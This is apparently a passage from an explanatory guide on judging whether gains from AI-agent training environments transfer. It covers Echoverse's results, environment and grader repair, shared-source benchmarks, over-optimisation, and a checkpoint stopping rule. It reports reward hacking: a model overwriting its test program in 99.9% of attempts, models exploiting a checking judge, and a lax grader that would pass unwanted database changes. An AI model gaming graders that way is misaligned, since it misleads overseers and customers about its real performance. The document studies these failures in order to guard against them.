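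Comparing two kinds of training is still a better design than comparing one with no training. The training sets were similar in size, though the researchers did not match them example for example. They also saw a plausible mechanism, since the number of Hugging Face tasks on which the agent ran out of steps fell from 15 to 9 after deep training. In their detailed discussion, Pandya and colleagues read the results only as evidence that shallow training *can* do harm, and say they don't estimate how much depth helps.

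Echoverse's main training run used twelve environments and 21,009 successful examples from GPT-5.4. It raised the score of a model with 9 billion parameters from 36.5% to 67.1% on Echoverse's own tests. The gains were smaller on two outside benchmarks that use live sites, with scores rising from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager as a whole and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web.

The live benchmarks mostly test whether agents can find public information, while Echoverse trains them to make bookings and payments behind a login, so the gap between those gains doesn't show that the 31 points were fake. But the live benchmarks also can't confirm most of what the training was supposed to teach, and nobody has tested the agent on real bookings or payments.

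Another part of the study includes something close to a control, although the researchers don't present it as one. They trained one model only to use date pickers and another only to use search filters. On unfamiliar date pickers, date-picker training raised the score from 34.0% to 54.0%, and filter training raised it to 50.7%. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the skills reinforce each other. But filter training produced a gain of about 17 points, compared with 20 from date-picker training, so most of the improvement may come from general practice at operating web pages. A supplier that compared the date-picker model only with the untrained one would have overestimated the benefit of practising on date pickers specifically.

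### Repairing the environment before training on it

A failed attempt can mean that the agent made a mistake or that the environment, task or grader was faulty. Training on faulty tasks could teach an agent to avoid actions that would work in a real application. Echoverse tries to sort this out in a loop:

1. An agent attempts the tasks, and the grader scores the results.
2. Other agents examine the failures. They check whether the goal is reachable through the screen, whether the records it mentions exist, and whether the grader checked the right thing.
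3. The system groups failures with a common cause, then repairs the database, the application, the task or the grader.
4. It reruns the tasks and reverses any repair that breaks something else. A repair may not make the goal easier just to raise the pass rate.
5. Failures that remain on sound tasks show what the agent still needs to learn, and guide the next round of training.

One faulty part can ruin many tasks. In the booking environment, the control for setting the number of guests was unreliable, which made many correct bookings impossible. Repairing it raised the share of those bookings that agents could complete from 48% to 78%. In the chat environment, the grader no longer matched the data, and fixing the mismatch raised the share of gradable tasks from 34% to 99%.

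After two rounds of repairs to the booking environment, a model trained on its tasks scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. Part of that rise may come from a better test, because the researchers tested each model in the version of the environment it had trained in. They argue they can't separate the effects of the environment and the grader, since a repair also creates tasks that were impossible before. They could still run the older model in the repaired environment. If it scored 30% there, for example, better training would account for only 8.5 points of the increase.

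The loop also leaves some shared flaws in place. The repair process concentrates on failures, so it is less likely to find bad work that the grader accepts. Echoverse's grader for tasks that change data checks that the required change is in the database and allows any other changes. An agent that makes the right booking but also cancels somebody else's could pass. The held-out tasks use the same grader, so they couldn't reveal the problem. An auditor would have to inspect passing attempts for unwanted changes, or use a grader that rejects them.

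Pandya and colleagues used the live-site benchmarks only for testing. A developer should do the same with its independent benchmark. If engineers repair the benchmark and the environment together to suit the same agent, they can introduce the same mistake into both.

### When training and test share a source

Some transfer studies use benchmarks that are less independent of the training data than they look. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used language models to invent both the workplace and the agent's successful behaviour in it. Training on these examples raised a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters from 36.9% to 58.9% on τ²-Bench. But the language models started from about 5,000 examples that the researchers describe as "in distribution" with τ-Bench, the earlier version of τ²-Bench.

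This is a fair way to test whether invented examples can prepare an agent for a known kind of task, but it can't show that the agent will cope with a different kind of customer service. A smaller Qwen model scored 23.8% without training, 35.7% after training on the original examples alone, and 49.3% after training on the invented ones. The original examples can account for about 12 points of the 25.5-point gain. The comparison doesn't show how much of the rest came from inventing examples, because the better model also had far more of them: 90,000, generated from the 5,000 originals.

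Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, took more care with the training grader. They start with a mathematical problem, such as how much stock a shop should order, and solve it exactly. A language model then turns it into a simulated business with tools. The reward compares the agent's result $u$ with the best possible result $u^*$ and the result of a simple default policy $u_0$:

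$$r = \frac{u-u_0}{u^*-u_0},$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. If the default earns $100, the best plan earns $200 and the agent earns $160, the reward is 0.6. No judge model decides the score, which removes one way to cheat.

Training raised the model's average score on five families of these problems from 0.204 to 0.815. Its score rose by 2.84 points on ten parts of BFCL, the tool-use benchmark, and from 0.700 to 0.794 on TravelBench, a travel-planning test. The most striking outside result was on E-Commerce Bench, a simulated year of running online shops, where the average final balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844. But that average comes from five runs per model, and eight of the study's nine authors also helped write E-Commerce Bench. The benchmark may be sound, but people with the same ideas about what a business simulation should contain built both the training and the test,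 so BFCL and TravelBench are better evidence of transfer.

Buyers can't use these studies to reliably predict how much a gain in an environment will improve performance elsewhere. Shen and colleagues report a much larger gain on their own tasks than Mehta and colleagues do, but a smaller one on the BFCL tasks they selected. The studies used different environments, models and parts of BFCL, so comparing their results doesn't show which environment is better either.

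### When the training score keeps rising

A training environment can improve an agent at first and make it worse later. Early in training, the easiest way to raise the score may be to do better work. Once the agent has learned most of what it can from the environment, exploiting the grader may become easier than improving the work. The training score then keeps rising while an independent measure peaks and falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

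Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model as a stand-in for human judgement, and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. If $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), the large model's rating followed

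$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when the researchers generated many answers and picked the one with the highest proxy rating, and

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

when they used reinforcement learning. Here $\alpha$ is the early benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ is how fast the benefit wears off. The values differ between the two methods. In the first formula, the rating peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it rises to 1.25 at $d = 2.5$ and is back to zero at $d = 5$, even though the smaller model's rating may still be going up.

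Those experiments used chatbot answers and learned ratings, and the "true" rating also came from a model. Gupta and Joshi collect newer cases in which researchers could compare the training reward with a more reliable check:

| Grader used in training | What happened to the reward | What the better check showed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests for short Python programs | Inflated by 8.4 points | Accuracy on other problems changed by 0.2 |
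| A logic checker that looked only at the final labels | Kept rising | True performance stalled after about 250 steps |
| A model that rated each step of a maths solution | Kept rising | Accuracy on school maths fell from 71% to 31% |
| A test program that the model could overwrite | The model hacked 99.9% of attempts | It solved 1.2% of the coding problems |

A flawed grader doesn't always ruin training. The model never learned to exploit the weak Python tests, so they inflated its score without damaging its ability. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. In a deliberately simple experiment, a grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

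There is less evidence on agents that carry out long tasks. Gupta and Joshi found audits of agents' graders but no studies of how those graders' errors affect training. Echoverse offers some indirect evidence. As the researchers increased the number of training examples from 6,400 to 20,000 in the same environments, the average score on Echoverse's own tests kept rising. But the score on WebVoyager rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the score on Online-Mind2Web fell from 40.1% to 37.2%.

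This shows that the outside benefit levelled off, but it doesn't establish a decline. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, so the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 4 points, which is larger than the 2.9-point drop. The agent was also copying successful examples, not searching for ways to earn reward, so hacking is only one possible explanation. Adding more environments continued to help on WebVoyager, which suggests that the agent had little left to learn from the original ones.

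Echoverse's reinforcement-learning run raised the score on 125 held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0% in 50 training steps. Echoverse reports no live-site scores for that model, so it's unclear whether gains outside the training environment had peaked. The same is unclear for CoreCraft, which used a single pass through its training tasks.

### When to stop training

A developer can guard against over-optimisation by using the independent measure to decide when to stop training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward, with results for both the best and the final *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model). The following rule turns that advice into a procedure, but no study has yet tested the rule on coding agents.

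Before training, the developer chooses a benchmark with separate authors and a different kind of grader, and sets aside a further batch of tasks that nobody will use until the end. It scores a checkpoint on the benchmark at regular intervals. Training stops after two checks in a row fail to beat the best benchmark score so far. The developer then keeps the earliest checkpoint whose score is within one standard error of the best. Suppose the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 2 points (all the figures are invented):

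| Training step | Environment score | Independent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 52% | 46% |
| 200 | 61% | 50% |
| 300 | 69% | 51% |
| 400 | 76% | 48% |
| 500 | 82% | 43% |

The developer stops at step 500 and keeps the checkpoint from step 200. This choice loses one point on the benchmark, which may be noise, but avoids 100 steps in which the agent may have started to learn exploits. A developer who watched only the environment score would have chosen the checkpoint from step 500, which scores 7 points lower on the benchmark. Comparing transcripts from steps 200 and 500 should help show what changed.

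Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score makes that score slightly too high, just as picking the best of ten variants does. The developer should therefore report the chosen checkpoint's score on the batch that was set aside, and use a new batch for the next model, because repeated use turns an independent benchmark into another training target.

Models can learn to exploit the independent judge too. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained with a reasoning model as the judge, which learned to write answers that also scored highly with the stronger judge meant to check them. Customers' judgements are harder to replace but too slow to collect at every checkpoint, so the supplier can save the blind review of customer jobs for the untrained model, the chosen checkpoint and the control. If the chosen checkpoint does no better than the control on those jobs, the benchmark gain doesn't justify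 releasing it.
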